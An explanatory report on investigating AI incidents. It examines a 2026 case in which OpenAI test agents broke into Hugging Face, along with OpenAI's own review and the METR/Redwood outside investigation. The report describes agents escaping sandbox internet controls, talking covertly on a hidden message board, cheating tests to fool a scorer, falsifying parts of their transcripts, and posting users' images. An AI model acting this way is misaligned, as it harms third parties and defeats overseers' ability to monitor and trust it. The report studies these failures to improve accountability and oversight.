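# Who should investigate AI incidents caused by a developer's own models

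## Why the developer that caused an incident also holds the evidence

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or nearly did. Examples include a driverless car hitting a pedestrian and a chatbot giving one customer's records to another. Many recent incidents involve agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform millions of software developers use.

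When an AI model causes an incident, the company that trained it, its developer, usually has the records, the model and the staff who understand both. The developer also stands to lose from what an investigation finds. Victims, regulators and the public want an account they can trust, but they mostly have to get it from the developer or with its permission.

Definitions of an incident differ on whether they include near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses two terms. An "AI incident" has led to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property or the environment, while an "AI hazard" could plausibly lead to such harm (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both as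 incidents. The wider definition is better for thinking about investigations, because a near miss leaves the same sorts of evidence as an accident.

The harm alone rarely reveals the cause. An agent that deletes a customer's files may have misread its instructions, obeyed a malicious instruction on a web page, or learned in training that breaking rules is rewarded. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that a bad action is not enough to prove a model is working against its developer, and that researchers who have investigated apparent cases have largely found benign explanations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a flaw, found by researchers in 2025, that let an attacker's email draw confidential data out of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Outsiders could not tell from the public notices whether Copilot had failed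 to recognise the malicious commands or had recognised them and complied anyway, two faults that probably need different repairs.

### The evidence and who has it

The main evidence is the transcript, the stored record of one run of a model. It contains the model's actions and often its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting or answering. The chain of thought is the closest thing an investigator has to a statement of motive, but Ezell and colleagues point out that it does not always match the process that produced the action. They add that penalising a model during training for writing about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour.

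There are other kinds of evidence besides the transcripts. Tool and network logs record what the agent did to other systems and how those systems responded. An investigator can use the model itself to rerun the events and vary the conditions. Training records may show whether the developer accidentally rewarded the behaviour. Monitoring alerts, staff messages and interviews show what people knew and when.

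| Evidence | Who normally holds it | How it can disappear or change |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and chain of thought | The developer; a business that uses the model may have the prompts and answers without the reasoning | Deletion at the end of a retention period; tampering |
| Tool and network logs | The developer, the business using the model and the victim each hold a part | No log exists if nobody had switched logging on; newer entries overwrite older ones |
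| The model and its settings | The developer | The developer updates or retires the model |
| Training records | The developer | Fairly stable, but out of reach for everyone else |
| Monitoring alerts | Whoever runs the monitoring; for an internal test, the developer | Alerts expire, or nobody notes why staff dismissed one |
| Staff messages and memories | The developer, as employer | Automatic deletion of chats, fading memories, departures |

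The victim has only part of the evidence. Hugging Face could count roughly 17,600 automated actions in its own systems, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such logs show what an intruder did, but they do not contain its reasoning and may not identify whose model it was.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks AI evidence by how fast it decays. The working memory of the chips that run the model decays fastest, because the next request may overwrite it. Next is the full text the model was processing when it acted, which is usually lost when the request ends unless somebody saved it. Logs last longer, and the model's trained parameters and training data last longest. The parameters and data are often the best evidence of cause, but they usually stay with the developer,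 so the party that first suffers the harm tends to be the least able to explain it.

They illustrate this with an imagined AI financial adviser that begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer can trace the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm that deployed the agent has logs but no access to the model's internals, and reaches a medium-confidence finding about how the failure unfolded. A regulator who sees only the outputs can show that the behaviour was systematic but not where it came from, and then learns that the developer has already updated the model. Nobody has yet tested the proposed scheme on a body of real investigations, though its main observation hardly depends on such a test.

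Even the developer may not keep the evidence for long. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. Privacy is a good reason for such limits, but an investigator who arrives in the second month may find no records. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that lawmakers specify what data developers must preserve.

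Records can also be wrong. After the Hugging Face incident, outside researchers found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, all on a small scale, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Rerunning the model is not a sure way to check the records, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

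### What the developer stands to lose

The developer's conflict of interest has several parts, and they pull on an investigation in different ways.

Legal liability is the most obvious reason for a developer to avoid writing frankly about why a safeguard failed, because a document that helps its engineers would help a plaintiff just as much. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries into the Hugging Face incident that a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had begun by November 2026. Fear of liability can also affect what companies record before anything goes wrong. A note from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, warns that product liability for software may make it harder for companies to collect incidents at all. Many already log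 complaints and bug reports without using the words "harm" or "incident".

The developer also has sales and a share price to protect. Customers and investors can forget about a fault in one odd test set-up, but a fault in the way the company trains all its models casts doubt on every product. Even without lying, a company can stop investigating when it reaches the less damaging explanation. This is an argument from incentives, and it would be hard to prove that a company had stopped early for this reason in a particular case.

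Trade secret claims are harder to judge because companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their methods. Transcripts and training records would show rivals how a company builds its models. But an outsider who cannot see the withheld material cannot tell whether the company is protecting a trade secret or avoiding embarrassment. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of chain of thought, so the investigators paraphrased others.

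Finally, managers end up judging their own decisions. Any full account of the Hugging Face breach has to cover what people at OpenAI did about the warning signs reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues argue that inquiries which begin with the model's behaviour, and leave management's choices for later, "risk building the company's defense for it". This goes a little far, since preventing a repeat requires knowing why the model acted as it did, but the warning is sound when investigators are allowed to examine only the model's behaviour.

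The staff who witnessed those choices depend on the company for their jobs. Nguyen and colleagues note that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Koch (2026), whose organisation supports AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the risks of self-policing. Whatever the reasons for those dismissals, colleagues who watched them may hesitate to speak candidly to an investigator who reports to management.

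### The case for letting the developer investigate

Developers have serious reasons for wanting to run these investigations, starting with speed. Someone has to stop the agents, cancel stolen passwords, warn the victims and save the evidence that will be lost soonest. The developer's engineers can start within minutes, while an outsider first needs a contract, a security clearance and an introduction to the developer's systems. According to The Decoder, METR itself accepts that a full outside investigation could take weeks or months.

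Another reason is the developer's expertise. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company hypothesized that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, might have combined to cause the problem. It is hard to see how anyone could have arrived at that hypothesis without knowing which changes had gone into the update.

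In some cases, only the developer can run the model. OpenAI describes the model that mainly drove the Hugging Face incident as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release. No outsider had a copy to test. Only the developer can retrain such a model or change the safeguards around it, and it has its own reason to do so, because a fault it doesn't understand may recur. OpenAI said its investigation aimed to reconstruct what the agents did, understand why the safeguards had failed and prevent a recurrence. A developer can also argue that transcripts may contain users' private data, and that every extra person with access raises the risk of a leak.

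All of this supports having the developer act first and do much of the technical work. It gives less support to having the developer work alone, because a company can choose to share access. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an outside team needs to be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts or use the environments to reconstruct events, interview staff, and run automated searches of the training data. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in a review of earlier research that developers currently decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Ezell and colleagues also doubt that developers always use the best methods of causal analysis, and think developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

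Bringing in an outsider does not remove the problem by itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries, and that many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it.

### What an investigation is for

People who disagree about who should investigate often want different things from the investigation. Some want to find the cause so that the incident does not happen again, while others want to know who was at fault. Victims need protection, and the public needs to know what risks it faces.

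Suppose an AI agent being tested breaks into a pharmacy chain's computers and copies patients' prescriptions. Patients need to know today whose records were copied. The pharmacy wants to wipe and rebuild every affected machine, which would protect patients but destroy some of the evidence. Engineers looking for the cause want the researcher who dismissed an alarm that afternoon to explain freely why it looked routine. A court deciding on compensation wants the same explanation as proof of negligence, so the researcher's lawyer advises silence. Journalists want the full story, but telling it would reveal a method of breaking into pharmacies' computers.

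A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify, which a court can enforce. Without the power to issue one, an investigator sees only what the company agrees to show. Legal privilege lets a company withhold certain communications with its lawyers and work done for them. If the company has its lawyers commission the internal inquiry, it may be able to withhold the resulting analysis, but the underlying logs generally don't become privileged just because a lawyer has read them.

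A no-blame investigation looks for causes and lessons without deciding fault or liability. This is meant to help witnesses speak more openly, and air accident investigators have long worked this way. Courts and prosecutors still have to settle responsibility separately.

An inquiry's scope is the set of dates, systems and questions that the investigator is allowed to examine. An investigator can answer every question within the scope correctly and still miss the decision that mattered, if it was made a week before the period covered. Redaction is the removal of information from a report before publication. It can protect patients or keep an attack method private, but it can also spare a company embarrassment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that when METR staff reviewed part of a safety report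 by the developer Anthropic, the company had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. It adds that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers' conclusions did not change. Readers can use the disclosure to judge the arrangement, but they cannot tell from it whether the reviewers would have written a more critical first draft without the veto.

Five questions bring these arrangements into the open, whether the investigator is the developer, an invited outsider or a government board:

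1. Who chose the investigator and set its scope?
2. What could the investigator compel people to hand over or answer?
3. What evidence did the investigator actually see?
4. Who controlled what the public could read?
5. Did people believe the findings, and did anyone act on them?

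## OpenAI's investigation of its own models after the Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident began during a routine test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test, a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. Working as agents, the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. An internal research prototype did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI offers to customers, played a smaller part.

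Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, 2026.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal software service. More agents find such notes, and the service becomes their message board. |
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. |
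| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 5 | After agents overload the software service, OpenAI opens a security incident, finds signs of an administrator-level compromise and starts rebuilding the service. |
| July 7–8 | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests. Within about a day, agents are back on the internet. |
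| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, run commands on dozens of its servers and copy four private code repositories. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it. |
| July 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its own data. |
| July 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool flags unusual activity in the software service. Responders begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. |
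| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably the intruders. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its models' role. |

OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to work out that its own agents were behind the break-in. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI realised that both companies were looking at the same break-in when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of the credentials, according to notes on OpenAI's later conference talk in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server, so the company might eventually have traced the agents itself.

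OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account, on July 21, that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was true of the July 19 alert, but OpenAI did not mention the warnings in May, June and early July, or Hugging Face's part in making the connection.

### How OpenAI investigated

OpenAI chose to investigate the incident itself and decided what to examine. Teams from across the company reported to its executives and worked with outside lawyers and consultants. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversaw the review. OpenAI calls this independent oversight, but does not state in its report what the committee asked for or whether it ever disagreed with management.

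OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company and the best known of its consultants, to validate the key findings about what the agents did in OpenAI's network, at Hugging Face and elsewhere, and to suggest changes to technology and procedures. The technical report contains no separate statement from CrowdStrike, so readers cannot tell which findings CrowdStrike checked or whether it questioned any. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour and published their own report.

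OpenAI could question its employees and search its own systems without anyone's permission. It had no such power over the other companies involved, so it relied on Hugging Face and JFrog, the maker of the software service, to cooperate.

OpenAI had far better access to the models and their history than any outsider could have had. It used automated monitors to search millions of past runs for behaviour like that seen in July. It found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research prototype, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. The more serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents had also become more common.

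OpenAI also tested its safeguards on evidence from the incident. It concluded that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This result is useful, but it is weaker evidence about the next incident than it may seem, because OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after studying this case. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the test, since OpenAI holds both the transcripts and the monitors.

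OpenAI controlled the timing of its disclosures. It added details to its July announcement on July 28 and 29, and staff described the agents' message board on August 5 at Black Hat, a security conference. By then, ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) had relayed a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that an agent had left notes for later agents. The technical report came out three weeks after the talk.

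### What OpenAI found and what it left out

OpenAI was fairly direct about its technical failures. It had not monitored the models' written reasoning during these tests, although it did so for much of its other work. It had also given agents tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

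OpenAI's handling of the early warnings is a worse failure, and OpenAI explains it less well. An internal team saw agents using the message board in May, and on June 27 responders linked the suspicious activity to a test in which agents were using the service as a message board. Yet the leaders who dealt with the July 5 incident did not know the board's significance. OpenAI does not explain why on-call staff thought the test could continue, what they knew about the May sighting, or who else heard about the alert.

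The report ends with a table of key technical events. It includes what responders did on July 5 and July 19 but omits the May sighting and the June 27 alert, both missed chances for OpenAI to stop the agents. The table does cover in detail what the agents did in those weeks.

OpenAI published two documents on August 26 that differ in how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". According to both documents, OpenAI published its findings on the models before it had finished reviewing how staff detected and responded to the warnings.

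The documents also differ on why the agents attacked. In July OpenAI had described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test, and the technical report also presents agents looking for solutions online. According to the companion post, most agents already had the correct answers by cheating, but kept going because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that METR and Redwood also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer.

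This difference affects what OpenAI should fix. Removing impossible tasks may help with agents that go to extremes to find an answer, but it is less useful against agents that have an answer and hide how they got it.

OpenAI found that models had tried to alter the logs of their own actions, but said that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. However, METR found falsified passages in some of the transcripts it evaluated. Both statements could be true if they concern different copies of the records, but OpenAI's report doesn't provide enough detail to tell whether they do.

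Forlini noted that OpenAI's technical report did not include the prompt it gave the agents, any code, or the real messages its staff had shown at Black Hat. The prompt is important because it would help readers judge whether the agents were clearly told what was off limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report had essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or OpenAI's employees.

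The complaint about the models' reasoning is a little unfair to OpenAI as a whole, because the companion post includes more than a dozen short excerpts of that reasoning. But OpenAI chose the excerpts, and they tend to be the vivid ones. The complaint about the employees' reasoning applies to both documents.

OpenAI did act on its findings, even where this delayed its own work. By July 25 it had stopped training and running the research prototype. In August it said its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold. It extended monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the people on call on June 27 would have had to justify letting the test continue if OpenAI had classed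 the alert as severe.

### What Hugging Face's records could check

Hugging Face began its own investigation before it knew whose agents were involved. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said the company was working with outside forensic specialists and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company had also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models blocked the work because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own machines.

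Hugging Face's fuller timeline, published on July 27, covers about 17,600 actions that it recovered. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the daily counts as 3,779 on July 9, 1,135 on July 10, 7,677 on July 11, 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. Some of these actions must have taken place outside Hugging Face, since the count begins two days before OpenAI dates the break-in. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, according to a passage quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Without those logs, Hugging Face's account would presumably have been much less detailed.

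Hugging Face's records are a good check on OpenAI's account of the dates and damage. If OpenAI had claimed that its agents entered only one server, or left on July 11, Hugging Face could have shown otherwise. It could also establish for itself that the agents had not tampered with the public models and datasets its users download. Forlini found Hugging Face's timeline more technical than OpenAI's report, with lines of code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems.

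The two accounts are not entirely independent, because OpenAI contributed to the July 27 timeline. The July 16 disclosure is better evidence because Hugging Face wrote it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, and its broad description of the intrusion has held up.

Hugging Face's records were much less help in explaining why the agents acted. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the timeline, inferred from the agent's conduct that it "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving fairly cautiously. That was a reasonable reading of the actions, but the transcripts OpenAI later quoted show that at least some of the agents had recognised the problem. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and others refused to take part for ethical reasons. Only OpenAI had the text of this reasoning.

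Hugging Face also could not have learned from its own systems about the May sighting or the decision on June 27. It had no way to know how many other organisations the agents had reached.

On the day OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed the company had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Four days later he called for "radical transparency". He said he had met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details of the hack for the industry to study, and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, ITPro reported.

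Others had made similar requests. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, wanted a detailed transcript, and that former board member Helen Toner asked for far more detail about the case and about how AI companies use their own models internally. OpenAI's August documents answered many of the factual questions, but they consist of a narrative and selected excerpts. Other researchers cannot use them to test OpenAI's explanation as they could use full transcripts.

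Hugging Face also had reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. OpenAI was its customer and had brought it into a programme that gives defenders access to OpenAI's cybersecurity capabilities. Delangue was also asking for a large contribution. A victim with these ties is not a disinterested investigator, though none of this suggests that Hugging Face held anything back.

### Lawyers and the written record

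OpenAI describes CrowdStrike and its other outside experts as "retained to assist counsel". After a data breach, American companies commonly have a law firm hire the forensic investigators, hoping that legal privilege will cover the investigators' work.

Having lawyers hire the investigator does not always keep the report confidential. In 2019 the bank Capital One revealed that a hacker had obtained data on about 100 million people in the United States, and customers sued. The bank's lawyers had hired the forensic firm Mandiant to investigate, and Capital One refused to hand over Mandiant's report. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered it to do so. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work before the breach, and it had shared the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have obtained a similar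 report even without the prospect of a lawsuit, so the legal protection for material prepared for litigation did not apply.

The ruling helped the customers get the facts, but it also gave other companies a reason to produce less useful reports. A company can strengthen its claim to privilege by hiring an unfamiliar firm, showing the findings to fewer people and leaving out practical advice. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) documents lawyers doing these things, based on interviews with more than sixty people, including lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and restricted their contact with the client's own staff, and some wanted no written report at all. The interviews show how a company can pay for an expert investigation and still learn too little from it to prevent the next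 breach, though they cannot establish exactly how common each practice is.

OpenAI published a long account with a detailed plan for repairs, which many breached companies never do. Lawyers were involved, but that does not prove they removed anything. Still, the gaps in the account are where one would expect a cautious lawyer to leave them. OpenAI has published almost nothing about what the on-call staff were thinking on June 27, which a plaintiff trying to prove negligence would want to know.

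### The wider review

In early September the public learned of another episode, in which OpenAI's agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki for roughly two months earlier in the year to exchange tips on cheating in tests. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that outside researchers had traced more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees.

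OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It argued that the industry had no standard for when to disclose. This argument has some merit. Axios noted in August that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, and each developer was largely deciding for itself what to make public. But OpenAI had just published a long report about agents that used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, so it is hard to see why it needed an industry standard to disclose this episode as well.

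Later that month OpenAI described a much broader review. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company explained that it had first understood the incident mainly as a security problem. That probably narrowed the early search. A security team wants to know which systems an intruder entered and how to fix the vulnerability. If the underlying problem is how the models behave, investigators also have to look for other places where the models did something similar.

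OpenAI found more effects as its investigation continued. In July it had reported that agents used four outside accounts in the Hugging Face incident and a few more in other tests. By late September it had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It had also found 53 instances in which agents posted users' images to unlisted addresses on image-hosting sites. OpenAI had said in August that the Hugging Face activity did not affect customer data. The images came to light in the wider review, so they do not contradict that statement, but it would have been false if applied to all of OpenAI's research agents. The company was still working backwards through its records, one month at a time.

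Around the end of September, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and did not link the firings to METR or the incident. Korbak said the company had told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Outsiders cannot judge which account is right without the evidence behind the company's decision. In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

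## The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face incident, METR published a proposal for outside investigations of serious AI incidents. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day, and three researchers started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. They were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, both on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR.

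METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site over three visits and published their report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's. Unlike Hugging Face, they could read the agents' reasoning during the attack. But OpenAI decided which questions they could answer, which records they saw and how much of its private information they could publish.

### The terms

The researchers took no fee, in line with METR's usual policy, but they accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

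OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13. It told the researchers that a model had first gained administrator access to the agents' message board software on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. Hugging Face's records and the transcripts both support the end date, but checking the start date was outside the investigation's scope. Nearly every transcript the researchers read came from July 7 or later.

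The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. The first six resemble questions in METR's July proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The seventh was a fair question, because the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and METR concluded that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. But a developer would probably rather hear about a flaw in the test than a flaw in how it trains its models.

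Many other subjects were out of scope:

- what agents had done on message boards during training since May
- the agents' further compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13
- whether agents used the same message board to attack organisations other than Hugging Face
- how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could correct it
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
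- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how well OpenAI investigated the incident, and its plans for repairs

METR's July proposal had covered the origins of bad behaviour in training, the wider pattern and the potential for worse harm. The Decoder reported that the agents' underlying "motives" were central to the proposal. The August investigation could examine the motives that agents wrote down, but not how the agents had acquired those motives.

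The scope also left out management. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff had advised that a suspicious test need not stop. None of the seven questions concerned that decision, although it fell within the dates OpenAI set. The researchers never reviewed OpenAI's account of its own conduct. They did not see its report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. The two reports agree on several points. Because they came out on the same day, readers could easily have assumed that one was a check on the other.

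OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outsiders' report except a general description of the scope and terms, which it had agreed at the outset to let them publish. According to a statement on the first page, the text notes every removal that was important to the conclusions. OpenAI took out some context on how it had trained and used the research prototype, and some figures on the length of the transcripts. The private version contained more than 100 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning before OpenAI imposed its limit of thirty.

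Between August 1 and August 21, the researchers sent OpenAI six versions of the report. OpenAI's comments covered more than trade secrets, and in response the researchers corrected the report and changed its structure, emphasis and tone. Without the earlier drafts, readers cannot tell whether those changes made the report clearer, gentler or both.

### How the evidence grew

OpenAI originally planned a single visit of two days. It invited the researchers back twice because they kept pointing out what was missing.

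| Visit | Transcripts | Message board records | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 that OpenAI had selected, then about 200 more | About 150,000 reconstructed entries, then the full 1.2 million late on the last day | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | The same 1.2 million entries, with time to decode them | A better picture, but with most of the agents' activity missing |
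| August 15–16 | 1,196 chosen by a simple search, making about 1,300 in all | The same entries, now linked to the agents that wrote and read them | A nearly complete record of the period in scope |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments, because agents had to cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. The researchers reassembled them into more than 70,000 messages and files.

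OpenAI had found the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This was a sensible way to start a security investigation because it quickly finds agents carrying out the break-in. But it can miss agents that planned, encouraged or argued about the attack elsewhere, which makes it a poor way to learn why hundreds of agents joined in.

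During the second visit, the researchers measured how much they were missing. They took 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They identified the agent behind only three of those 15. In their next draft, they warned that they might have missed important events. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

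On August 3 the researchers had offered OpenAI a choice between supplying much more data and publishing sooner with a clear warning about the gaps. OpenAI had chosen to go ahead with the existing data, saying that a complete set would take much longer to assemble. After confirming the 30% figure, it collected a larger set and invited the researchers back. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, because the agreement as published did not oblige it to do so. If it had refused, the outside report would have rested on less than a third of the relevant activity.

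The new search was much simpler. It picked out every transcript of the test between July 7 and July 13 that mentioned the main message board, which came to 1,074 transcripts from the research prototype and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Besides yielding more data, a simple rule lets an outsider understand exactly what it would leave out. For example, an agent that took part in the attack without using the board would not appear unless the earlier search had caught it.

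With the wider data, the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on the last visit, according to Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis. The researchers learned only then that agents had falsified some of the records, and how agents had divided the work into large joint projects. Until that visit, they had thought a word that kept appearing on the board was the name of a project phase, but it was part of the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Greenblatt wrote that they reached a decent understanding of many of these things only on the final day.

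They then checked the coverage again with a new sample of 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. For six more, they identified an agent that probably wrote the message, or the program that posted it, but not the action itself. One remained unexplained. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because many transcripts were missing pieces, partly due to resets of the agents' working environments.

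A sample of 100 is small but good enough for this purpose. With 93 successes, the 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 97%, far above the earlier 30%. But the test only measures how well the transcripts match the board, so it doesn't cover messages agents sent elsewhere. The researchers searched the transcripts for other channels and found several, which they think carried a small minority of the traffic.

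The researchers also depended on OpenAI for the rest of their evidence, because they could not search its systems themselves and had to ask for data. OpenAI attested that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and the researchers noticed no sign that it had. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the researchers estimated the times from clues such as agents checking the clock. OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions so that the researchers could test this method.

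They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they describe as forthcoming. They had asked to speak with people investigating the incident, and they report no interviews with the on-call staff or managers. That fits the scope, but it means the outside report has no testimony about why OpenAI missed the earlier warnings.

The investigators could not run the research prototype, the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told METR that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that nobody could rerun the test with clearer instructions, or without the impossible tasks, to see whether the agents still attacked. The investigators had to infer causes from what the agents wrote at the time.

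### Using AI to investigate AI

The three researchers could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. METR reports that transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the units in which language models process text. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would contain about 975 million words. Reading them once at 250 words a minute would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work for one person. Three people working sixteen hours a day for six days would have had fewer than 300 hours in total.

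By the last visit, OpenAI was letting the researchers process up to 400 million tokens a minute, so a model could in principle process all 1.3 billion in under four minutes. The researchers had AI agents search the complete set for twelve kinds of behaviour, follow up on the results and write reports for humans to check.

The investigators mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. OpenAI supplied the credits and, after the model's safeguards interfered with the analysis, a version with them turned off. METR does not say whether it could have used another company's model. OpenAI would presumably have been reluctant to send its models' raw reasoning to a competitor. The investigators might have avoided that problem by using a model they could run themselves on OpenAI's computers, as Hugging Face did on its own machines, though perhaps with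 weaker analysis.

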